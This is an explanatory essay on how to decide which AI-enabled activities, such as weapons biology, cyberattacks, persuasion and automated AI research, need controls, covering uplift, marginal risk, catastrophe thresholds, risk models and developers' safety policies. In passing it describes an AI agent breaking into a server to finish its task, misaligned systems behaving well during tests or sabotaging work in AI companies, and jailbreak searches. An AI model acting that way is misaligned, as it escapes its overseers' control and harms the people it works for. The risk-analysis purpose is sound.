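# Which AI-Enabled Activities Need Controls to Prevent Catastrophe

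## Activities, catastrophes and control measures

People use artificial intelligence to design experiments, find flaws in software, do research on AI itself, advise governments and write political messages. Most of this work is harmless or useful, but a small part could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. AI companies, legislators and risk researchers have to decide which part that is and what to do about it. Here, an activity is a kind of work that someone does with an AI system's help, and a control measure is any technical, organisational or legal step that prevents, limits or monitors such work.

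Deciding which activities need controls is harder because the leading AI systems are general-purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. For example, a model that writes working code can also help to write malware.

### One model, four users

In June 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5. Suppose four people ask it for help: a vaccine researcher who wants to grow a virus more efficiently, a would-be poisoner who wants a toxin, a network defender who wants to find the holes in her company's servers before somebody else does, and a campaign manager who wants messages that will move undecided voters. Which of them should the model refuse?

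Stopping the poisoner while helping the other three is hard because the model receives only text, and the poisoner can write the same text as a pharmacologist. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two cases where honest work looks like weapons work. Scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. The defender has a similar problem, because she searches for flaws in the same way an intruder would.

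According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5 passed most questions on biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so the vaccine researcher and the poisoner got the same treatment. It did the same with cybersecurity requests. The defender could avoid this only if her employer belonged to a small vetted group with access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity restrictions. The filters didn't affect the campaign manager, because they covered only cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. In August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Questions on virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model.

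The vaccine researcher's loss was real, but the company accepted it because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". That judgement concerns the size of the possible harm and does not imply that political persuasion is harmless. Harmful persuasion is also harder to define than toxins. Bengio and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness, from rational persuasion, which works by honest argument, but note that researchers disagree about the boundary. A filter for the campaign manager would have to classify each message without an agreed boundary.

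### Dual use and uplift

Work is dual-use when it serves both protective and harmful purposes. The vaccine research and the defender's search are both dual-use. A chemistry textbook is too, so the label alone cannot justify a restriction.

The concept of uplift narrows down which activities need controls. Uplift is how much better someone performs a task with AI than with the other tools available. A poisoner who learns from Fable 5 only what he could have found in a library book has gained no uplift. Defenders can gain uplift too, in which case a restriction deprives them of the same help it denies attackers.

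Whether a model needs controls can depend on which "other tools" it is compared with. In the launch announcement, Anthropic compared its models with sources such as internet search engines. For the design of new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, instead assumes a world with no AI better than the best models of 2023. Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds to what would exist without it, so its baseline also includes rival AI models. Suppose five companies already sell models that are equally good at chemistry. A sixth such model needs a filter if it is compared with a search engine, because it gives its users plenty of uplift, but it adds almost no marginal risk and may not need one on that basis. Each of the six companies could then cite the other five as a reason not to add a filter,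 and the combined danger would remain.

### Activities, capabilities, sectors and settings

Lists of AI dangers tend to mix different kinds of things. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and found that one scheme could not classify them all. Entries such as "diffusion of responsibility" and "noisy training data" are not on the same level. They built two schemes instead, one for causes and one for subject areas. The second scheme's 24 subdomains still include an action (using AI to develop weapons), a property of a model (dangerous capabilities) and a condition of the industry (competition between developers).

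Anyone who wants to control something has to know which kind of thing it is. Hacking shows why.

Breaking into a network without the owner's permission is an activity. A rule against it applies to the act itself, so AI companies filter requests for help with it and courts punish people who do it. The rule's effectiveness depends on how well companies and courts can distinguish intruders from defenders.

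The ability to find unknown flaws in software is a capability that a model has whether or not anyone uses it, so the rule applies to the model itself. The developer tests the model before release and adds protections once it passes a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that calls for stronger control measures. This approach covers uses that nobody thought to list, but it also restricts defenders who look for flaws in order to fix them.

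A rule for the finance sector applies to banks, which might have to divide up their networks and keep offline backups whatever tools the attacker has. But sectors are broad. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website of a 2026 expert study, divides the economy into 14 sectors. Its "national security" sector consists of the armed forces, so it includes both missile-warning centres and barracks canteens.

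The term "high-stakes setting" is narrower and means a workplace where an AI system's errors or sabotage could have very large effects. The nearest-term example Anthropic gives is the major AI companies, where an AI system could interfere with how its successors are trained and tested. Anthropic expects government to become a high-stakes setting later. Controls in these settings also apply to routine tasks, because even an AI system that only tidies code inside an AI company has access that a hacker would want.

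The risk subdomains overlap, which affects any ranking based on them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the expert study behind the MIT website, asked 272 specialists to rate the 24 subdomains. One subdomain covers deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and another covers dangerous capabilities however the harm comes about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so high ratings for the two may reflect the same concern.

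### Three routes to harm

In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. The poisoner is the plain case.

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, and it may do so even when it is working for someone trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues class misalignment as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability such as invented facts and faulty code. Testing has some chance of exposing an unreliable system's mistakes, but a misaligned system might behave well during the test.

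The third route is slow structural change that nobody intends, in which no single step looks like an attack or an accident. Ministries, firms and armies each hand over a few more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or faster, until people can no longer take the decisions back. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. Saeri and colleagues describe a related argument that rulers and employers have always needed other people's labour and consent, which gives strikes, boycotts and votes some of their force, and that this force may weaken as AI takes over the work.

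One activity can lead to harm in all three ways. A criminal can direct a cyberattack; an AI agent (a system that acts with little supervision) can break into a server because that is the quickest way to finish its task; or rival states can automate their cyber forces until neither dares to slow them down. Vetting customers helps with the criminal, but it does very little about the agent, whose user may have passed every check, and nothing about the rivalry. Uplift, which measures how much an AI system helps a person, is also designed for misuse and is irrelevant when the system itself is the source of the harm.

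Published lists of AI risks include intentional and unintentional risks in nearly equal numbers. Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks they collected from these lists by intent and found that 34% were intentional, 35% were unintentional, and 31% had no clear intent stated in the original source. Because these percentages count list entries, they reflect what has worried researchers and provide little evidence of how often such harms occur.

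### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophe generally means harm far beyond an ordinary accident or crime, but three recent definitions set very different thresholds for it.

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most capable models, sets the lowest threshold for a catastrophe. Its text, reproduced by the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

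Saeri and colleagues gave their experts much higher figures, while Anthropic uses no figures and prefers what it calls the plain meaning of the term.

| Definition | Deaths | Money | Other harm | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | None | Required |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | Civilisation-scale harm, for example to democratic norms or privacy | Not required |
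| Anthropic | No figure | No figure | Existential threats, fundamental destabilisation of global systems | Not required |

Hypothetical events show how much these definitions differ. If an AI system gave a terrorist expert help with a nerve agent and 60 people died, the event would be a catastrophe under SB 53. On the expert study's five-step scale it would be only "substantial", below "severe" and "catastrophic", and it would fall well short of destabilising the world. Thousands of separate AI-run frauds that cost $150 billion over five years would pass the study's monetary threshold but would not meet SB 53's definition, which requires a single incident. A gradual slide into permanent dictatorship, with few deaths, would meet the study's and Anthropic's definitions but not SB 53's, because the single-incident rule excludes nearly the whole structural route.

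The definition also excludes some misuse. On a plain reading, it does not cover a gang that steers a model through a cyberattack step by step, because the gang is supervising the model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of model to which these systems belong. That last exclusion amounts to an uplift test, and a fairly strict one for developers, because it does not apply merely because a competitor's AI would have supplied the same answer.

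SB 53 pairs a financial threshold of $1 billion with a human threshold of 50 casualties, or $20 million per person. The study pairs $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. These ratios weren't meant to price a life, but they mean that a disaster could reach the study's financial threshold long before it approached the human one, so an expert who gives a high probability of "catastrophe" may have had financial losses in mind. Saeri and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

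Anthropic's wording avoids false precision, but two careful readers could disagree about whether a given event qualifies. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic does set a benchmark of consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

### The main control measures

Refusals and filters act on single requests. A developer can train a model to decline dangerous requests, or can run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block or divert the dangerous ones. Every filter misses some dangerous requests and stops some innocent ones, and developers who fear a catastrophe set theirs strictly enough to stop many innocent ones. Determined users look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get it past these controls. Before the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak. They found none in over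 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

Verified access checks who is asking instead of what the request is. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that life scientists and security teams can now apply for fuller versions of the company's models through two verification programmes. This is the measure that would help the vaccine researcher.

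Monitoring is meant to detect patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many harmless-looking steps. Staff at an AI company can monitor the AI systems inside the company in the same way.

Limits on what an AI system can access or change matter most when the risk is misalignment. An engineer can cut off a system's internet connection, block its access to sensitive files, or require a second reviewer for any code it changes. A system with bad aims then has fewer ways to act on them.

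The controls described above depend on the security of model weights, the numbers produced by training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without filters, identity checks or logs. So can anyone who downloads weights that a developer has published.

Governments can require a licence for an activity or sale, or ban it. ERP Today reported in *life sciences AI* that in 2026 the Trump administration lifted an export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, imposed some weeks earlier because of cybersecurity concerns. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations.

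Some controls apply outside the AI system. Firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are, which Bengio and colleagues list among the defences against biological attack. These checks can stop an order whether the buyer got the sequence from an AI model, a journal or a colleague.

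## How risk theory ranks activities

Every control measure costs money or gets in the way of honest work, so companies and governments have to choose where to use them. Engineers who design reactors and aircraft have faced this choice for decades. For each hazard they estimate how much harm it would do in an average year, and they give the largest estimates the most attention. The basic formula multiplies three quantities:

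*risk = how often the hazard arises × the chance that it leads to harm × the size of the harm*

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this formula to AI-assisted attacks. They multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the average harm from a success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and one in 50 succeeds and causes an average of $100,000 in harm, the risk is $2 million a year.

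Statisticians call this figure the expected harm. Suppose an activity could end in several ways, with harms h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and with yearly probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃. Then:

*expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …*

The term "expected harm" is a little misleading, because that amount of harm may never occur. If an activity has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing 500 deaths, its expected harm is five deaths a year, but in any given year there are either 500 deaths or none.

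### Three invented activities

This example uses invented activities and numbers. Activity A is weapons biology, with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people. Activity B is cyberattack, with a 1-in-20 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000. Activity C is fraud and manipulation, which cause 200 scattered deaths every year, for instance when victims lose their savings or follow false medical advice.

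| Activity | Expected deaths a year | Rank by expected deaths | Rank by frequency | Rank by chance of one event that kills more than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weapons biology | 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 2 (0.1% a year) |
| B: cyberattack | 50 | 3 | 2 | 1 (5% a year) |
| C: fraud and manipulation | 200 | 2 | 1 | 3 (none) |

Each column suits a different purpose. A health ministry that wants to save the most lives over many decades would use expected deaths and start with A. A police force would see C every day and probably never see A. A regulator using a test like the one in California's SB 53, a single incident with more than 50 casualties, would start with B. The regulator's ranking also depends on the threshold. If it were 5,000 deaths in one event, only A would qualify.

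If A's probability were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, its expected deaths would fall from 10,000 to 10 a year, and it would drop from first place to last. It would fall behind C at probabilities below 1 in 50,000 and behind B below 1 in 200,000. All of A's expected harm is tail risk, meaning harm from rare and very large events, so its rank depends on one small probability that nobody can observe directly.

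### What AI adds

Restricting an AI system can prevent only the harm that the system adds, its marginal risk. In terms of expected harm:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the AI system − expected harm without it*

Anterola and colleagues calculate this difference for each route to harm and add up the results. AI can increase the difference through any term in the formula, by allowing more attempts, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making each success more damaging.

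The ranking by marginal risk can differ from the ranking by total risk. Suppose activity A would have a yearly probability of 99 in 100,000 if nobody had AI, and that AI raises it to 1 in 1,000. AI then adds 100 expected deaths a year to the existing 9,900. If AI accounts for all 200 of C's expected deaths, C has twice A's marginal risk, although A's total risk is 50 times larger. A government might still spend more on A, for example on vaccines and disease surveillance, but restricting AI could prevent more expected deaths from C.

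The choice of baseline also matters. If a developer compared each new model with the previous one and found a 10% increase in risk every time, risk would grow about 2.6-fold over ten releases, though no single comparison would look alarming. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline would show the cumulative increase.

### Models that follow each step

Causal-pathway models estimate probabilities that can't be looked up, such as the yearly probability of a catastrophic cyberattack, by splitting a scenario into steps and estimating each one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts used fault trees, which start from a disaster and work back to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which start from one failure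 and follow what happens as each safety system works or doesn't. For example, if a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the backup pump fails one time in 100, that path has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year.

The research organisation SaferAI and its co-authors adapted this method to hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and published one baseline in full. In that baseline, a gang of about ten people rents ransomware from a larger criminal group. The gang breaks into a firm of 75 to 250 employees through an unpatched internet-facing program, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

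The baseline describes a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues started from roughly 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware. They narrowed these down by size, target and method until about ten gangs remained. For the number of attempts they had three estimates. The gang's available working hours suggested 150 a year, records of past successes suggested 350, and the income needed to keep the gang together suggested 400. They settled on 200. They then estimated the chance of getting through each step, given that the gang had got through the one before:

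| Step | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Find a vulnerable firm and prepare the tools | 100% | 100% |
| Break in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather valuable data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
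| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt files and block recovery | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the most likely values together gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, since only about 30% of victims pay the ransom. The estimated annual loss is therefore 10 gangs × 200 attempts per gang × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

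Next they estimated how AI would change each figure. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware scenario. Expert time is expensive, so the team also had an AI model play five different experts for all nine scenarios. For the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' most likely values were about 12 gangs and 215 attempts, with a 66% chance of breaking in, 61% of running code and 76% of gaining administrator rights. No step's probability changed by much more than 11 percentage points, but the small gains compound when multiplied in the same way as the baseline, raising the chance of success from 6.4% to about 11% and the yearly cost from $102 million to roughly $260 million.

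That figure is uncertain. When Murray and colleagues ran simulations that drew on the full range of each estimate, 90% of the results lay between about $9 million and $1.7 billion. The human experts also expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, and the difference could exceed a factor of ten. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered the estimate for espionage and for ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

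The structure may be more useful than the totals. In a chain where every step must succeed, halving the chance that any one step succeeds halves the expected harm, so a defender can pick whichever step is easiest to block. AI can add little to a step that already succeeds nine times in ten. It has the largest effect on steps that used to stop people, so an evaluator checking whether a model is dangerous should test those first.

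Real attacks don't always follow the model's chain. A gang that steals the data but fails to encrypt the files can still demand money, yet the model counts this as a failure. The model also leaves out defenders who improve their own tools in response, and it works poorly for attacks that nobody makes today. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers who go after the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The baseline number of such attackers is zero, so multiplying it by any factor still gives zero, even if AI makes the attack possible.

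For catastrophes, how a model treats very large losses matters most. The $102 million comes from about 128 successful attacks a year, each causing less than $1 million in damage, far below SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in a single incident. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare attacks probably cause enormous losses, and that experts asked for an average and a range are likely to account for these badly. They suggest modelling such losses separately and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

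Anterola and colleagues tried to extend the method beyond hacking. For cyber risk, they added a factor for how a developer releases a model. Public access through the company's own servers counts as 1, access for vetted customers counts as less, and downloadable weights can count as more. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculated that a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows in order to keep the harm added by a model that can carry out a whole network attack below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year. They chose many of the inputs themselves as illustrations, and the $500 billion could plausibly range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at $100 billion, the harm added by public access would be well above $1 billion a year.

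When they applied the same method to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to estimate the risk. For automated research, they stopped using expected harm and proposed watching for a jump in the speed of AI progress instead. Their work therefore provides no common scale for comparing the three activities. It also lacks an estimate for biological weapons, which moved from first to last in the invented example when one probability changed.

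### Models that start from assumptions

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six risks from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a deadly agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Mapping these steps shows where someone could intervene, even if nobody can say how likely each step is.

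In a conditional threat model, a writer assumes some facts about the future without argument and examines how a catastrophe could happen if they hold. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales assumes that power will stay divided among many governments and companies, that change will be slow enough for people to respond, and that no AI agent will pursue a goal without limit. These assumptions exclude the best-known story of AI takeover, in which a system seizes the world's resources for some trivial purpose. Bales concludes that AI could still plausibly destroy humanity's long-term potential by another route.

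Readers can easily mistake a conditional probability for an overall one. Suppose a route to catastrophe has a 10% probability if a model's assumptions hold, and those assumptions have a 30% chance of being true. If the route is possible only under those assumptions, its overall probability is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. It would rank below a second route with an overall probability of 5%, even though its conditional probability is 10%.

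### Limits on tolerable risk

A ranking shows which activities are most dangerous but not whether any of them is safe enough, so other industries also set limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, safety engineers usually require operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

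Koessler and colleagues propose similar limits for AI. A limit might state that a system must not raise the chance of a cyberattack above a certain cost by more than a set number of percentage points. Setting limits in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that its results are acceptable after seeing them, and helps it spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. But risk estimates are unreliable, and a firm limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. For now, Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on those thresholds. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk limits.

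These numbers are hard to apply to AI. An aircraft has a natural unit of exposure, the flight-hour, but a limit for an AI model could be set per question, per user, per release or per year. The British limits have a further problem because they apply to each person's risk. Activity A has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, but its 10,000 expected deaths a year, spread over about eight billion people, come to 1.25 in a million for each person. That is barely above the line for "broadly acceptable" and far below the line for "unacceptable". A limit on each person's risk suits a reactor, which mainly endangers its neighbours. For a worldwide hazard, a regulator would also need to limit the probability of very large events, with stricter limits for larger death tolls. Koessler and colleagues find that limits with several pairs of probability and severity are already much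 more common than limits with one.

AI companies have been slow to state any such figure. One developer assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because it described dangerous capabilities without stating how much risk it would accept. Companies also tend to judge each danger separately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, or whether reducing another risk could make up for it.

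Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, drawn from arms control, that rejects this weighing and treats certain risks as intolerable regardless of any calculation. The bans on chemical and biological weapons and on anti-personnel landmines belong to this tradition. On this view, a regulator would prohibit help with a biological weapon outright, without needing to compare it with fraud.

### Why risk matrices can misrank hazards

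Organisations without good numbers often use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a colour in each cell that gives the rating. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies present their estimates in a matrix, with entries such as "unlikely" and "high". Ziosi and colleagues warn that such scores can create false precision, especially when people use them to compare different domains or to divide up resources. They cite a 2008 paper in which the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that a matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

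Even a risk matrix with only four cells can rank a less harmful hazard above a more harmful one. Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a dividing line at 0.5. Hazards that are low on both scales are green, those that are high on both are red, and the rest are amber. Hazard X has a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.45, so its expected harm (probability times severity) is about 0.20, and it is green. Hazard Y has a probability of 0.55 and a severity of 0.10, so its expected harm is 0.055, and it is amber. Anyone who follows the colours will deal with Y first, although X's expected harm is more than three times as large.

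Adding cells to the grid makes such errors smaller but cannot remove them. Two neighbouring cells on opposite sides of a probability line can cover the same severity band but have different colours. A hazard just below the line at the top of the band has greater expected harm than one just above the line at the bottom of the band, yet the first gets the lower rating. This happens wherever two colours meet along such a line, because grid lines are straight while points of equal expected harm lie on a curve.

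Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe. Among hazards in the four-cell grid whose probability and severity add up to 0.75, every green one has an expected harm above 0.125 and every amber one has an expected harm below it. Ranking a green and an amber hazard by colour would therefore always put them in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time. AI activities resemble this pattern, since fraud is common and usually limited, while a biological attack would be rare and very severe.

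The bands can also hide the most important differences in probability. In a matrix whose lowest band is "less than 1 in 100 a year", activity A stays in the same cell whether its probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, although its expected deaths change from 10,000 to 10. A range such as "between 10 and 10,000 expected deaths a year" expresses the same uncertainty that defenders of matrices could use to justify broad bands, and it also shows readers that A might belong at either end of the list.

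### Are the probabilities only guesses?

No AI-assisted attack has killed millions of people, so there are no past cases from which to calculate how often such attacks happen. Waiting for more data would not help much. If activity A had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to such an attack each year, a century would still pass without one about nine times out of ten. If the chance were 1 in a million, a century without an attack would be almost certain. Observing a century without an attack would therefore do little to show which probability is right, even though A would rank first at the higher probability and last at the lower.

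Engineers can list most of the parts of a reactor that might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that AI failures are harder to list because the systems are general-purpose and people use them in open-ended ways. Experts disagree about which scenarios to include and what numbers to assign to them. Individual estimates can also be odd. One of the nine experts in the ransomware study gave an AI-assisted figure that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

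These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but a decision-maker who doesn't write down a probability still has to act as if it had some value. In the invented example, a regulator who can fund only one programme to save lives, and who chooses to address fraud rather than weapons biology, is acting as if A's probability were below 1 in 50,000. Writing the number down lets other people challenge it. Murray and colleagues make a similar case for publishing their model, arguing that experts who disagree about the total can go through the steps and find the one they disagree on. If one person only calls a risk "high" and another calls it "moderate", they can't trace their disagreement this way.

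An approximate probability is sometimes enough to rank activities. If every credible estimate of A's probability lay between 1 in 500 and 1 in 20,000, A would still rank above C even though the experts disagreed by a factor of 40. If the estimates ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the order would be uncertain, and an honest analyst would report both orders. Surveys and forecasting exercises can supply such ranges, though they also have little precedent to draw on. The objection is therefore weaker within one activity, where analysts have crime records and can compare one step with another, than across activities, where they must compare a well-documented number for fraud with a conjecture about pandemics.

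### Harms that build up slowly

The other main objection is that lists of catastrophes favour sudden events. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risks, in which a single overwhelming event causes disaster, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms wear down a society until it can no longer recover. The gradual disempowerment argument, in which people lose influence as rulers and employers stop needing their work, describes an accumulative risk. Because no one launches an attack, an analyst has no number of attempts to enter in the formula and no moment of success to estimate.

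Bales presents a polycrisis model as complementary to Kasirzadeh's. In this model, AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, accidents and lower wages, which will interact to do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In the model, the combined damage could be large enough to amount to an existential catastrophe or to cause one. The individual harms can be fairly modest. Bales mentions the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million.

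The second claim challenges the usual method of estimating each activity separately and adding up the results, because that method leaves out interactions. In the invented example, suppose the manipulation in activity C makes people distrust health warnings, so a biological attack would kill 11 million people instead of 10 million. At an annual probability of 1 in 1,000, the extra million deaths add 1,000 expected deaths a year. That is five times the 200 deaths C causes directly, and an analyst who treated the activities separately would attribute all 1,000 to biology.

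This calculation shows that expected harm can include interactions and slow damage if the analyst models them. Activity C ranked second even though it involved no sudden event. The analyst also needs to choose the time horizon carefully. If C's deaths doubled every two years while A's stayed constant, C would overtake A in the twelfth year, but a ranking based on next year's deaths would not show this.

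Slow harms are much harder to quantify. Deaths are a poor measure of lost political influence, and no one has a reliable estimate of how strongly disinformation, unemployment and surveillance would reinforce each other. Chin includes gradual loss of control among six mapped risks but gives no probabilities. Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, and deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, leaving aside cases where AI helps defenders more than attackers. The argument is a good reason to consider controls for slow harms, but analysts cannot yet use it to rank them above or below a biological attack.

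## What AI companies and governments single out

Risk models cannot yet measure the dangers of biological weapons work, hacking and automated research on one scale, so AI companies and governments have used judgement to decide which dangers need stronger controls. Many have published lists, which are evidence of what they consider most dangerous, or at least of what they are prepared to act on. Nearly all lists of catastrophic risks include biological weapons. They differ over hacking, persuasion and AI research, and the reasons for these differences are often more informative than the lists.

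### Anthropic's four thresholds

The Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic put into effect in July 2026, version 3.4, contains a table of four capability thresholds.

Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and then use it. The threshold for new weapons applies to help for a stronger attacker, such as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace that specialist, from the design of the agent to its release.

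The threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings applies when people rely heavily on an AI system that has wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to act alone and hide what it does. A system can meet the threshold without being able to kill anyone, if its sabotage could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely in a way that nobody could reverse.

The last threshold, for automated research, covers AI systems that can replace large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speed up their work. It applies in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

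Within this threshold, Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research. It argues that AI research probably suits AI systems' current strengths, and that ability in this field is easier to assess than ability in the others. It also argues that automated AI research could by itself speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats would develop very quickly. Unlike ease of assessment, this last argument concerns danger. Tests of AI research would miss a specialised system that greatly accelerated weapons research but was poor at AI research, even though such a system would cross the threshold as Anthropic words it.

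Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, their effective scale grows ninefold a year. Two such years give 81-fold growth (9 × 9), so progress has doubled when a single year brings that much. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that it added this definition in April because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. That would be a lower bar, since researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily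 make AI improve twice as fast.

Anthropic chose the field of AI research partly because it is easier to assess, but assessing it is still difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

Anthropic's recommended controls imply a rough ranking of the four thresholds, with automated research first, though Anthropic does not rank them itself. For known weapons, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous by using or stealing the model. For new weapons, the argument should also hold for well-funded groups. For automated research, it should hold for teams backed by the most powerful states and for the developer's own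 staff, including the chief executive.

These are recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic changed this in version 3.0, in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances. The table is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic fears than of which controls will exist when a model crosses a threshold.

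The table has no row for cyber operations or for persuasion. Anthropic explains this only in general terms in its introduction to the policy, writing that the policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most, while its usage rules and research on societal effects deal with other concerns. The company's high bar for catastrophe may partly explain the omission. Few cyberattacks would destabilise global systems, although an attack that disabled banks or power grids in many countries might. Even so, Anthropic filtered cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 as strictly as requests about biology.

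### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's equivalent policy, and it sets out more openly how a danger gets onto the list. OpenAI tracks an AI capability if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
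- **Severe:** the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** the same outcome is not already possible, at that scale or cost or for that attacker, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

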